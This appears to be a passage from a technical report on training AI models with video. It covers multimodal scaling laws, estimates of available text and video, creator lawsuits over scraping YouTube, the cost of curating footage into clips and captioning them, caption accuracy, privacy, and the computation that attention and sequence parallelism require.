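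This happens because language benefits greatly from extra parameters, and a mixture of experts supplies them without adding computation per token. The developer can then use more of the budget for text. Shukor and colleagues found a similar shift. Their mixture-of-experts models, which used one of eight experts for each token, had an average data exponent of 0.656, compared with 0.473 for dense models.

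The gap therefore narrows because the model needs more text, while its need for visual data stays the same. On Tong and colleagues' figures, making a dense model 100 times larger multiplies the optimal amount of text by about 180. With a mixture of experts, the same increase in active parameters multiplies it by about 750. A mixture of experts makes the two kinds of data easier to balance, but it doesn't relieve a shortage of text.

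### How experts divide between text and images

In Tong and colleagues' 13.5-billion-parameter model, the router chose most experts more than three times as often for text tokens as for image tokens, even though part of the training loss pushed it to use all the experts about equally. The researchers see this specialisation in text as consistent with their scaling laws, since language gains more from additional parameters.

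Tong and colleagues' model used largely the same vision experts throughout image generation, from the early steps, when the picture is mostly noise, to the later steps that add detail. Some video generators, such as Wan, have separate experts for the early and later steps.

Manually reserving one expert for text and one for vision improved perplexity on web text only from 14.80 to 14.79, so the router had evidently already learned a good division of experts between text and vision.

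In Shukor and colleagues' models, experts specialised most in the first layers, less in the middle ones, and more again in the last. The researchers suggest that the middle layers represent more abstract features, which text and images can share. They also found that a learned router did better than a fixed rule that sent image tokens to one set of parameters and text tokens to another. Both studies used still images to classify experts, so they don't show whether a model trained on enough video would develop experts for motion.

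### How much text and video exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate of available data. For text, they started from about 250 billion web pages in Google's index, with an average of 7,000 bytes of text each and about four bytes per token. They arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10 to 40 percent of web text was good enough for training, but that a model could usefully learn from the same text several times. These two adjustments brought the estimate to about 300 trillion tokens, which they expected language models to use up between 2026 and 2032.

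Villalobos and colleagues began their video estimate with YouTube, where users upload more than 500 hours of footage every minute. That is almost a trillion seconds a year, or about 9.5 trillion over ten years. To include other sites, they divided the ten-year total by YouTube's 7 percent share of internet traffic. This implies about 135 trillion seconds of video, or more than four million years.

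They then had to convert seconds into an equivalent amount of text. An earlier study had suggested that an image contains at least as much information as three text tokens, while image encoders commonly use hundreds of tokens. Villalobos and colleagues took the geometric average of the two, about 30, and counted each second of video as one image. But these inputs don't produce the figure they published:

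$$\frac{9.46 \times 10^{12} \times 30}{0.07} \approx 4{,}050 \text{ trillion}$$

Their table gives 1,350 trillion tokens, which matches the calculation at 10 tokens a second instead of 30. Hwang and colleagues still cited the lower number in October 2026, as about 2.6 times the indexed web.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, later published a much lower count of footage. Its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts the internet's video at around 10 trillion seconds and assumes 22 tokens a second, based on an efficient way of encoding images. That comes to 220 trillion tokens, less than half as many as in the indexed web.

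| Conversion rate | Tokens per second | With 10 trillion seconds | With 135 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous speech, as text | 4 | 40 trillion | 540 trillion |
| Rate that fits the published table | 10 | 100 trillion | 1,350 trillion |
| Epoch AI | 22 | 220 trillion | 2,970 trillion |
| Rate that Villalobos and colleagues describe | 30 | 300 trillion | 4,050 trillion |
| Gemini, default setting | 100 | 1,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
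| Cosmos 3 latents | 5,400 | 54,000 trillion | 729,000 trillion |

The lower of the two counts of footage is more plausible. The higher one comes from dividing by YouTube's share of traffic, which assumes that the rest of the internet has as much video per visit as YouTube, although much of that traffic goes to search engines, shops and news sites. Epoch AI's 10 trillion seconds may be somewhat low, since it is close to what YouTube alone would hold on Villalobos and colleagues' figures. But even in its high-end scenario, Epoch AI assumes only 40 trillion images and seconds of video combined.

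The rows of the table also measure different things. The rates of 10, 22 and 30 are estimates of how much a second of video is worth compared with text. The Gemini and Cosmos 3 rates are the number of tokens those models process, and using more tokens doesn't make the footage proportionally more informative. The bottom row therefore doesn't mean that video offers a hundred times as much knowledge as the web.

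No single exchange rate between video and text is right for every purpose. Adding video to training has not clearly improved models' language ability, so a second of silent footage may teach a model nothing about writing a contract. It may still teach more about how cloth folds than any amount of text could. Villalobos and colleagues also suggest that most of the useful information in videos may be in the speech, which would limit the value of video to four or five tokens a second.

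### Is there enough?

The largest training sets that developers have described use a small part of this footage. NVIDIA trained its early Cosmos model on 20 million hours of video (72 billion seconds), or 0.7 percent of Epoch AI's estimate.

Tong and colleagues' scaling law suggests that a very large dense model could need the entire stock of video that Epoch AI estimates. If a 1-billion-parameter model needs 20 billion visual tokens, a typical amount for text at that size, a 100-billion-parameter model would need about 50 trillion. At one frame a second and 256 tokens a frame, that is 200 billion seconds of video, or 2 percent of the stock. A 1-trillion-parameter model would need 2,600 trillion tokens, or 10 trillion seconds, which is all of it. The starting amount is a guess and the extrapolation is very long, so this shows only that some conceivable model could exhaust the supply. A developer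 could also get more training tokens from the same video by sampling more than one frame a second or repeating clips.

Even before any legal question arises, filters remove much of the footage because it is static, duplicated or low-quality. Some videos also become unavailable. Only 17 million of the about 20 million YouTube videos in YT-Temporal-1B, a research collection, were still accessible when Hwang and colleagues used it to build their training set.

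On the other hand, people can produce new video much faster than new text. Villalobos and colleagues point out that manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously for a year, they would capture more than 1,000 times as much footage as even the larger estimate. Most of it would show little of use, such as empty rooms, but a company that needed video of kitchens or warehouses could record it deliberately, whereas nobody could commission a hundred trillion words of good prose.

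### Scraping and the lawsuits over it

For an outside developer, access may be more limiting than the amount of footage. YouTube's terms of service generally prohibit downloading videos or collecting them automatically without permission. Creators accuse several AI companies of doing so anyway.

In one of the early cases, the YouTube creator David Millette filed a class action against NVIDIA over the training data for its Cosmos video model (Cole, 2024, *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation*). He accused the company of unjust enrichment and unfair competition.

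More recent cases rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that bans bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. Ted Entertainment (a company with YouTube channels), the creator Matt Fisher and the golf channel company Golfholics brought one such case against Apple in their *Consolidated Class Action Complaint*.

The main legal dispute is whether YouTube's protections control access to videos or only copying. The DMCA bans the act of bypassing an access control, but not the act of bypassing a control that only prevents copying. AI companies argue that because anyone can watch a public YouTube video, the protections only control copying and the ban doesn't apply. In a separate case against OpenAI, Ted Entertainment (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs reply that permission to stream a video isn't permission to obtain the underlying file.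 They cite protections including YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code that a video player has to solve before it can fetch the file.

The plaintiffs also insist that their claims concern circumvention, not copyright infringement. Companies accused of infringement can argue that training is fair use, but that defence may not excuse bypassing an access control. The DMCA allows courts to award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a developer found to have bypassed the protections on a million videos could owe between $200 million and $2.5 billion.

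Judges have so far let several of these claims proceed, starting with a music case. In April 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed Sony to pursue its claim that the music generator Udio had bypassed YouTube's protections to copy recordings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026). Udio had argued that YouTube's system only controlled copying.

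Four rulings on video models followed. In August, a federal judge ruled that Snap must face creators' claims (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026). On 9 October, Judge Richard Seeborg let the case against Apple go ahead (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026). Apple had argued that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the law.

The same month, a California judge refused to dismiss a suit against ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The judge found it plausible that the company had harmed the creators and bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. In early November, a New York judge refused to dismiss a suit against the video company Runway, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

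These rulings don't establish that any of the companies broke the law. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The creators still have to prove what the companies did, and a later court could adopt the narrower reading of the DMCA. But the companies have not been able to get these cases dismissed by arguing that YouTube videos are free for anyone to watch.

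Proving what a company did may be difficult. In June, Amazon asked a Seattle court to dismiss a suit over its video model Nova Reel, arguing that the creators hadn't linked it to particular datasets. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* quotes Amazon calling the allegations "entirely speculative". Developers seldom name the websites they collect from, even in the summaries that EU law requires, so creators often have little direct evidence until a court orders a company to produce its records.

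### Licences and owning a platform

Buying licences avoids this risk. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's agreements with Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media, but these are mainly sources of text, and Epoch AI gives no prices. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per minute of video, 1 million hours would cost $60 million, and the 20 million hours behind the early Cosmos model would cost $1.2 billion. Few companies could afford that, so those relying on licences would probably have to buy smaller, carefully chosen collections.

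Google has an advantage because it owns YouTube. It can reach the stored files without bypassing the site's protections, and it keeps its access when YouTube blocks rivals' scrapers. It also has titles, viewing records and other information that could help it select useful clips. But creators keep the copyright in their videos, so Google still needs its agreements with them to cover training.

A company that owns a large video platform may still need video from elsewhere. ByteDance and Snap both have huge collections of users' clips, yet creators accuse both of taking videos from YouTube. If the accusations are true, the companies must have wanted something their own platforms lacked, perhaps longer recordings or a wider range of subjects. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, but Hwang and colleagues used YouTube clips for their experiment there. They may have chosen a public collection so that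 other researchers could repeat the work, although the 3 million missing videos mean that only someone with a stored copy could repeat it exactly.

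## How is raw footage turned into training data, and at what cost?

After obtaining footage, a developer has to select the parts worth training on. NVIDIA describes its pipeline for this in *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025), its report on Cosmos-Predict2.5, a family of video generators with 2 and 14 billion parameters. The company started with more than 200 million videos averaging about ten minutes each. On average, a video yielded about 30 clips, only one of which was used for training.

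*VidaForge* (2026), a paper from several institutions in Shanghai, notes that many technical reports on leading video models devote little or no space to how raw footage is turned into training data. The paper presents its own open pipeline and provides a rare public record of the time, hardware and failures involved in each step.

### One video through the pipeline

Suppose the video is a ten-minute cooking tutorial. It opens with a title card, then cuts between the presenter's face and hands chopping onions. It has a logo in one corner and music over most of the soundtrack.

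The program first rejects files that are broken, too small or too long. It then transcodes the rest, decoding each video and saving it again in a standard format that every later step can read. This loses a little fine detail. In *ZEGO*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the web for first-person footage of people working with their hands. They note that web files often contain repeated frames, which inflate the stated frame rate. A video labelled as 60 frames a second may have only 30 different frames a second, and a model trained on it could learn that objects move in jerks. Pan and colleagues decode each file to check, and reject it if more than 30 percent of the frames in its moving passages are copies.

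Next, a detector looks for cuts between shots. If it misses one, a clip may show a raw onion turning golden from one frame to the next. If it mistakes a flash of light for a cut, it splits one action in two. Developers then discard very short shots. NVIDIA's minimum is five seconds, while Pan and colleagues use ten. In a sample of 200 web videos, the ten-second minimum removed 86 percent of the shots but only 29 percent of the running time. Software then crops out black borders, and may trim the edge of a dark scene by mistake.

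Most of the remaining losses come from filters. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA scored how attractive each clip looked, then how much motion it contained and how much text covered it. Further filters detected technical distortion and editing effects, such as a video inside a video, and a vision-language model made the last check. A classifier then removed video games, cartoons and other animation, because their physics is often unrealistic. In the tutorial, the title card would probably fail for its text and a still shot of the finished dish for its lack of motion.

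*VidaForge* gives its scoring formulas, which show how such filters go wrong. If $v$ is the average change from frame to frame and $r$ is the share of examined frames that look like a scene change, the motion score is

$$s_{\text{motion}} = \left(1 - 2^{-v/8}\right)\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{r}{0.05}\right)$$

A clip with $v = 8$ and no apparent cuts scores 0.5. If 2.5 percent of its frames look like cuts, the score falls to 0.25, and at 5 percent it is zero. The program examines eight frames a second, so four lightning flashes could reduce the score of a ten-second storm clip to zero. The formula also doesn't distinguish a moving object from a moving camera, so a shaky shot of a blank wall may pass.

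The text filter has a similar weakness. It measures the area that text covers without reading it, so it treats an advertising banner the same as a worked equation on a blackboard. The Shanghai researchers set a lenient limit, and text caused only 0.07 percent of their rejections. For *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA flagged clips with text overlays, motion blur or compression noise but kept them for pretraining. It rejected static videos, rotated videos and split screens.

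Deduplication removes copies, which waste computation and give too much weight to whatever people repost most. *VidaForge* uses two methods. A perceptual hash reduces each frame to 256 bits that barely change when the frame is resized, and the program links two clips if at least 80 percent of their sampled frames differ by no more than 31 bits. A video encoder also turns each clip into a vector, and the program links clips whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. This second method can match separate recordings of similar events, so it might link two attempts at the same experiment even if a ball rolls off the table in only one of them. Removing either clip would remove the contrast between the two outcomes.

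A vision-language model then writes captions. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, NVIDIA divided each clip into five-second windows and had a 7-billion-parameter model describe every window at three lengths. Finally, the program sorts the clips into shards, large files that the training computers can read efficiently. NVIDIA grouped its clips by 26 types of content and by resolution, shape and duration, so developers can choose how much driving footage, for example, goes into each training stage.

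If the model will also generate sound, the soundtrack needs separate processing. Music added in editing is unrelated to the action on screen, and a narrator may describe events without appearing in the video. About 139 million of the clips for *Cosmos 3* had usable audio. NVIDIA pretrained on all of it and kept 18.8 million clips for mid-training. It used one program to separate speech from other sounds and another to check whether a visible speaker's lips matched the words, and it removed music unless someone was shown playing an instrument.

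### How much survives

NVIDIA split the 35 million hours of video behind Cosmos-Predict2.5 into more than 6 billion clips of 5 to 60 seconds. It kept about 200 million of them, a share it reports as about 4 percent. If those clips were of average length, they total at most about 1.2 million hours. For the previous model, Cosmos-Predict1, NVIDIA processed 20 million hours of raw footage and kept 30 percent of the clips, so the model trained on much less than 20 million hours.

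Cosmos-Predict2.5 produced better videos than its predecessor, but this doesn't show how much the stricter filtering helped, because NVIDIA also changed the architecture and the training method.

For *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA pretrained on 347.7 million clips from 3 billion source videos, or about one clip for every nine videos. Because a single video can supply many clips, this ratio isn't the share of videos that were kept.

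Yields are far lower when a developer wants one particular kind of event. Pan and colleagues ran about 900,000 searches in many languages for crafts, repairs, cooking and similar tasks, and found about 230 million candidate videos. They wanted continuous first-person shots of working hands, each more than ten seconds long. To avoid downloading everything, they first checked a few preview images from each video, and this removed about 96 percent of the candidates. The rest ran for 2.07 million hours. Cut detection, hand detection and a test for movement kept 15.2 percent of that time. GPT-6 Astra then checked a sample of the surviving clips and confirmed that about 90 percent of the footage was what they wanted. The combined yield is

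$$0.04 \times 0.152 \times 0.898 \approx 0.0054$$

or 0.54 percent. For footage that was also free of watermarks and subtitles, it fell to 0.44 percent.

These percentages measure the footage the pipeline recovered, which may be much less than the usable footage that exists. Pan and colleagues also ran the later steps, apart from the GPT-6 Astra check, on the sample of 200 videos, which had not gone through the preview check, and kept 8.8 percent of the running time. If those videos were typical of the search results, the preview check must have discarded most of the usable footage.

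The choice of hand detector also affected how much footage the system recovered. From the 117.6-hour sample, one detector recovered 3.1 hours, another recovered 7.9, and the two together recovered 10.4. Hands often disappear briefly behind tools, and when Pan and colleagues allowed no such gaps, the combined system recovered only 5.8 hours. The final dataset still contains 39,400 hours, more than ten times as much as Ego4D, a well-known collection that volunteers recorded with wearable cameras.

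### What each step costs

The fullest public accounting comes from *VidaForge*. The researchers processed 800,000 videos into 3.14 million clips of up to ten seconds, about 6,475 hours in total. Some steps ran on 800 ordinary processor cores. Others ran on H200s, which are NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) designed for AI. Multiplying the running time of each step by its hardware gives the cost:

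| Step | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcode | 5 h 00 min | 4,000 core-hours |
| Detect cuts | 5 h 27 min | 4,360 core-hours |
| Cut into clips | 12 h 42 min | 10,160 core-hours |
| Extract frames and sound | 55 min | 730 core-hours |
| Score exposure, contrast and motion | 1 h 35 min | 1,270 core-hours |
| Score appearance | 2 h 26 min | 78 GPU-hours |
| Measure text | 2 h 47 min | 89 GPU-hours |
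| Find copies by hash | 13 h 40 min | 10,930 core-hours |
| Find copies by encoder | 2 h 47 min | 89 GPU-hours |
| Apply the selection rules | 15 min | 200 core-hours |
| Label camera movement | 18 h 34 min | 446 GPU-hours |
| Write captions | 6 h 37 min | 318 GPU-hours |
| Assign content tags | 8 h 07 min | 390 GPU-hours |

The steps would take about 81 hours if run one after another. The last three, in which vision-language models describe the clips, account for 82 percent of the GPU time. A developer that trains on raw video without captions, as Hwang and colleagues did, avoids most of that computation.

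No video or clip failed before labelling began. Camera labelling failed on 82 clips, captioning on 49 and tagging on 3,091, about 0.1 percent of the total. However, success in these steps only means that the model's answer had the required format, so a caption could still be wrong.

Most of these costs grow in proportion to the amount of footage, but the search for copies can grow much faster. An exact search compares each frame's hash with all the others, so doubling the collection roughly quadruples the work. Going from 3 million clips to 6 billion would multiply the work by more than 3 million. NVIDIA avoids this by grouping similar clips into clusters and comparing clips only within each cluster.

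### Why expensive models run last

In a separate benchmark in *VidaForge*, a 27-billion-parameter model captioned 10,000 clips in 642 seconds on eight H200s:

$$\frac{8 \times 642}{3600} \approx 1.43 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At that rate, captioning the 200 million clips that NVIDIA kept for Cosmos-Predict2.5 would take about 28,500 GPU-hours, or a little over a day on 1,000 GPUs. Captioning all 6 billion clips would take about 860,000 GPU-hours, or about five weeks on 1,000 GPUs, and nearly all the extra work would go into clips that NVIDIA later discarded.

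The benchmark time excludes frame extraction. At the speed in the table, extracting frames and sound from 6 billion clips would add about 1.4 million core-hours. Captioning ran about 40 percent faster per GPU in the large run than in the benchmark, which would reduce the two totals to about 20,000 and 610,000 GPU-hours. NVIDIA used a smaller captioning model, but its clips were longer and needed a caption for every five seconds, so its actual compute use differed from these estimates.

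Pan and colleagues first filtered their footage with cheap detectors, so checking and labelling what remained with GPT-6 Astra cost only about $2.36 in input tokens per hour of the cleanest footage. They estimate that sending all the raw video to the model in 15-second pieces would have cost about $1,000 per hour of the cleanest footage. For the roughly 21,000 hours in their cleanest set, the totals are about $50,000 with filtering and $21 million without it.

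Developers may pay these costs several times. NVIDIA says that in preparing data for *Cosmos 3*, engineers reprocess the same clips whenever they have a better captioning model or a new quality standard. It built a new data system partly to avoid redoing finished work, and says that large captioning jobs now take weeks instead of months.

Richer labels take even more computation. In *μ0*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how points on hands, tools and objects move in three dimensions. They extracted the points' paths automatically from recordings of people and robots, at 2.4 to 3.3 frames a second on one GPU. Processing about 23 days of video took roughly 1,200 GPU-hours. That is a little over two GPU-hours per hour of footage, compared with about three GPU-minutes for captioning in the Shanghai pipeline. The paths record the motion itself, which a caption can only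 summarise, but at that rate extracting them from a million hours of video would take more than two million GPU-hours.

### More clips or better clips?

Filtering also leaves less footage to train on, so a developer with a limited collection has to repeat it. *VidaForge* tests whether filtering is worth the repetition. The researchers cut 200,000 videos into 716,000 clips. Their filters and deduplication accepted 352,000 and rejected 364,000. After setting some clips aside for testing, they trained a Wan 2.1 video generator with 1.3 billion parameters and a V-JEPA 2 encoder with about 1 billion, both from scratch. Every model trained on about 580,000 clips, counting repeats, and they ran each combination of model and data three times.

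| Training clips | Passes | Generator, VBench | Encoder, Something-Something v2 | Encoder, Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and rejected | 1 | 60.6 | 16.3% | 27.2% |
| Accepted only | 2 | 59.7 | 15.7% | 26.9% |
| Random half | 2 | 59.5 | 15.3% | 25.5% |
| Rejected only | 2 | 59.4 | 15.1% | 25.8% |

VBench measures the quality of generated videos and how well they match their prompts. The Kinetics-400 column shows results from one run per dataset, and the other columns show averages of three runs.

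Training for one pass over all the clips gave better results than two passes over the half that the filters accepted. This held in all three runs on both VBench and Something-Something v2, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps, even though they are small. The accepted clips also beat a random selection of the same size, but the generator's scores differed by only 0.26 points and varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so the evidence that these filters improve a generator is weak.

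How strictly a developer should filter depends on how much footage it has. A university group with half a million clips should probably use all of them. A company with 6 billion can filter strictly and still have more than enough clips to avoid repetition, so the relevant comparison for it is between accepted and random clips at equal size, where filtering did slightly better.

The models were small, and the researchers stopped training before the generators could reliably produce coherent videos. The encoders recognised about 16 percent of actions on Something-Something v2, compared with 72 percent for a smaller V-JEPA 2 with full training. Clean footage might matter more later in training, once a generator has learned the basics and its remaining faults are in the details. NVIDIA takes this approach with Cosmos 3, using a broad collection for pretraining and stricter standards for much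 of the mid-training video. The test clips also came from a public research collection, which is presumably cleaner than the open web, so the result doesn't show that developers can train on everything they download.

Loss on held-out clips was a poor guide to which data was best. Loss was lowest for generators trained on accepted clips and for encoders trained on rejected clips, but neither group had the best benchmark scores. For the encoders, this is probably because V-JEPA 2 produces its own targets, so a low loss may only mean that the targets are easy to predict. In these runs, the encoders' loss rose late in training while their accuracy kept improving.

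### Ugly footage that shows useful physics

Filters for attractive, well-lit clips can remove footage that shows how things behave. Exposure and contrast caused 46 percent of the rejections in *VidaForge*, counting each clip under the first test it failed. With the paper's formula and threshold, a clip fails if about a tenth of the picture is nearly black throughout. This would exclude a candle burning in a dark room and many laboratory demonstrations, which people often film against a black background to make the motion easier to see.

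Motion filters introduce a different bias. A model that never trains on still scenes gets little evidence that objects usually stay where they are. This may be partly why Wan 2.2, given a picture of a rubber duck on a table, added a hand that touched it. Nobody seems to have tested this by training a generator with and without static clips.

NVIDIA partly made up for such losses in Cosmos-Predict2.5 by gathering separate footage of robots, driving, industrial sites, human movement and physical events such as breaking glass and colliding balls. For this footage, it skipped the final check by a vision-language model and applied only some of the other filters, with adjusted settings. Preparation can also distort the physics. NVIDIA sped up robot videos with very slow movement to make the pace more consistent. In a video played at double speed, a dropped object appears to accelerate four times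 as fast as it should.

### What captions get wrong

A captioning model can invent details or omit things that are in the clip. To measure both errors for *Cosmos 3*, NVIDIA splits each caption into separate claims. Precision is the share of claims that a vision-language model judges to be true after checking them against the video. Recall is the share of facts on a human-curated list that the caption mentions. If five of a caption's six claims are true, its precision is 83 percent. If it mentions five of the ten facts on the list, its recall is 50 percent.

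NVIDIA found that ordinary descriptive captions were often precise but incomplete, especially for complex scenes. It switched to a fixed form with fields for subjects, lighting, camera work, interactions and physical changes, which raised recall considerably with little loss of precision. The precision score could still miss some errors, because the model that checks the captions may misread the same details as the model that wrote them.

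The most detailed evidence on caption bias concerns still images. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared seven public sets of captions with its own. Almost every caption in two of the public sets began with a stock phrase such as "The image shows", compared with fewer than 1 percent in four others. These openings therefore depend on the captioning model and its instructions, and can be avoided.

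False claims were harder to avoid. In comparisons with four of the public sets, the share of claims that the image didn't support was 5 to 16 percentage points lower in the new captions. This means at least 5 to 16% of the claims in those public captions were unsupported, according to the two models that checked them.

A captioning model can get more wrong with video than with still images, including the order, speed and direction of events. The Shanghai pipeline gives its captioning model two small frames for each second of video. At that rate, at most one frame would show a falling cup in midair, so the model would have to guess how it fell. The model also receives labels from the earlier camera-movement step, so mistakes in those labels can end up in the caption. A generator trained on such captions may follow prompts about objects well but prompts about motion badly, even if the footage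 shows the motion clearly.

### People in the footage

Most of this footage shows people, who may not know that a company is training on it. In the collection that accompanies *VidaForge*, the tagging model found a person in 82 percent of the clips. Many were filmed in homes, and even a clip that shows only hands can reveal someone's kitchen or a letter on the table.

Blurring faces is the most direct way to protect privacy. NVIDIA did this for one set of 208,000 pedestrian images used in *Cosmos 3*. Blurring is less practical when a generator has to produce realistic people. NVIDIA's audio mid-training set includes 6 million clips in which a visible speaker's lips match the audio, and blurring the faces would hide the lip movements the model is meant to learn from.

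The two open datasets handle privacy differently. The Shanghai researchers distribute the video clips and ask users to respect the privacy of the people in them. Pan and colleagues publish links, timestamps, hand positions and descriptions, so users have to download the footage from the original site. If an uploader deletes a video, later users can't get it, although earlier users may still have copies.

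Pan and colleagues filter out most shots of someone talking to the camera, which reduces the number of faces. They also let creators opt out or ask for removal. But the opt-out is of little use to a guest or passer-by, who may not know the video exists, and removing a clip from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already trained on it.

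## How much computation does training on video take?

Preparing the clips takes much less computation than training on them. Captioning the 200 million clips behind Cosmos-Predict2.5 would take about 28,500 GPU-hours at the Shanghai pipeline's speed, while pretraining the largest Cosmos 3 model took roughly 2.4 million, judging from NVIDIA's published token counts and speeds. Most of the pretraining time goes into the main network's arithmetic. The rest depends on how well engineers keep thousands of GPUs busy with clips of very different sizes.

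### A million hours of video

The formula $C = 6ND$ comes from counting operations. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on a million hours of video, or 3.6 billion seconds. The table assumes H100 GPUs, which can perform up to 989 trillion 16-bit FLOPs a second. No training run reaches that speed. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* reports that NVIDIA's 14-billion-parameter model reached 33 percent of it on 4,096 H100s, and the table assumes the same percentage. The table also assumes a price of $2 an hour per GPU, taken from *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), HPC-AI Tech's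 report on an open video generator. That price is for the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more memory.

| Tokens per second of video | Total tokens | FLOPs | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Gemini's current default) | 0.36 trillion | $2.2 \times 10^{23}$ | 180,000 | $0.4 million |
| 263 (Gemini's earlier rate) | 0.95 trillion | $5.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 480,000 | $1 million |
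| 5,400 (Cosmos 3 latents at 720p) | 19 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 9.9 million | $20 million |

With 10,000 GPUs, training would take about two days at 263 tokens per second of video and six weeks at 5,400. Training a model to generate footage in detail therefore takes about 20 times as much computation as training one only to answer questions about the same footage. These figures don't include attention or the encoders, and attention can take more computation than everything in the table.

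### When attention costs more than the rest

In attention, the model compares each token with every other token it may draw on. In a model with $L$ layers and attention vectors $d$ numbers wide, each comparison takes about $2d$ FLOPs per layer, and mixing in the result takes another $2d$. The backward pass triples this. For a sequence of $s$ tokens, the computation per token is therefore

$$C_{\text{token}} = 6N + 12\,L\,d\,s$$

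The first term doesn't depend on the length of the clip, but the second grows in proportion to it, so the computation for attention over the whole clip grows with the square of its length. If each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in a language model, the second term is half as large.

Cosmos-Predict2.5's 14-billion-parameter version has 36 layers and attention vectors 5,120 numbers wide, so the two terms are equal at about 38,000 tokens. NVIDIA trains it on 720p clips of 93 frames, which last 5.8 seconds and take up 84,480 tokens:

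| Tokens in the clip | Length of the clip | Share of FLOPs spent on attention |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7 seconds | 21% |
| 38,000 | 2.6 seconds | 50% |
| 84,480 | 5.8 seconds | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 69 seconds | 96% |

Measurements agree well with this calculation. *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's report on its open generators, states that attention can take up to 95 percent of training time at a million tokens. *AdaCluster* (2026) timed video generation and found that attention took 67 percent of the time at 70,000 tokens and 84 percent at 180,000. In *WaveAlign* (2026), the share reached 90 percent at 364,000 tokens.

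Published figures for Cosmos 3 allow another check of the simple formula. In pretraining, the largest version processed about 7.6 million image and video tokens per GPU-hour. Each token passes through 32 billion of the model's 64 billion parameters, so the $6N$ term accounts for about 404 trillion FLOPs a second per GPU. NVIDIA measured 673 trillion. The formula therefore missed about 40 percent of the work, probably mostly attention, even though much of the training used short or low-resolution clips.

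Clip length therefore affects the amount of computation as much as the number of hours does. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and vectors 10,240 numbers wide. At 5,400 tokens a second, training on a million hours of footage would take $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, including attention, if the footage were cut into ten-second clips, and $7.4 \times 10^{25}$ if it were cut into one-minute clips. At 263 tokens a second, with each token attending only to earlier ones, attention over one-minute clips would add just 13 percent to the figure in the first table.

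### Splitting a clip across GPUs

Developers normally spread training over many GPUs by giving each one different examples, and they can also divide the model's parameters among the GPUs. Neither method helps when a single clip is too long for one GPU. *Scaling Video Training with Parallelism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to solve this by dividing the sequence itself among GPUs.

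Most steps in a transformer handle each token separately, so they are easy to divide among GPUs, but attention is harder to divide because every token needs information from the others. NVIDIA uses a method called Ulysses, which divides attention by its heads, the parallel parts that each work on their own slice of every token's vector. The 14-billion-parameter Cosmos-Predict2.5 has 40 heads and splits each clip across eight GPUs, so each GPU starts with 10,560 of the 84,480 tokens. Before attention, the GPUs exchange data so that each has every token in the clip, but for only five heads. After attention, they exchange data again to restore the original division.

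These exchanges take time in every layer. The 2-billion-parameter version, which splits a clip across only two GPUs, ran them at 36.5 percent of their peak speed, compared with 33.1 percent for the larger model. NVIDIA attributes the difference to the larger model's extra communication. Ulysses also can't use more GPUs per clip than the model has attention heads, although *Cosmos 3* reports that its limits of 32 and 64 GPUs caused no difficulty in practice.

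Ring attention has no such limit. Each GPU keeps its own stretch of the sequence and passes the data needed for attention around a ring, so that attention can be computed between every pair of stretches. *World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention* (2024) used it to train on sequences of about a million tokens, with Google chips equivalent to roughly 450 A100 GPUs. NVIDIA used ring attention for the first Cosmos generator but switched to Ulysses because it was simpler and needed less communication.

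GPUs that receive equal numbers of tokens can still do unequal amounts of work. Chen and colleagues give the example of LongLive-2.0, a generator that learns from a clean copy of earlier frames and a noisy copy of the frames it must predict. Joining the copies end to end and splitting the result equally would leave some GPUs with only clean frames, which contribute nothing to the loss. LongLive-2.0 instead gives each GPU both copies of the same few seconds of video. Together with a switch to 4-bit numbers, this made training 1.3 times faster on 16-second videos and 2.1 times faster on 64-second ones.

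Even then, training on long videos was slow. A training step took 40 seconds with 16-second videos, 119 seconds with 32-second videos and 640 seconds with 64-second videos. Doubling the length from 32 to 64 seconds made the step more than five times longer. Attention alone could have made it at most four times longer, so something else, perhaps memory or communication, must also have slowed it down.

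### Clips of different lengths

During training, each GPU usually processes some examples, then combines its results with the others' before they all start the next step, so the slowest GPU holds up the rest. This causes little delay with text because engineers can cut it into equal blocks, but in Cosmos 3's training data, the number of tokens per example varies more than a hundredfold.

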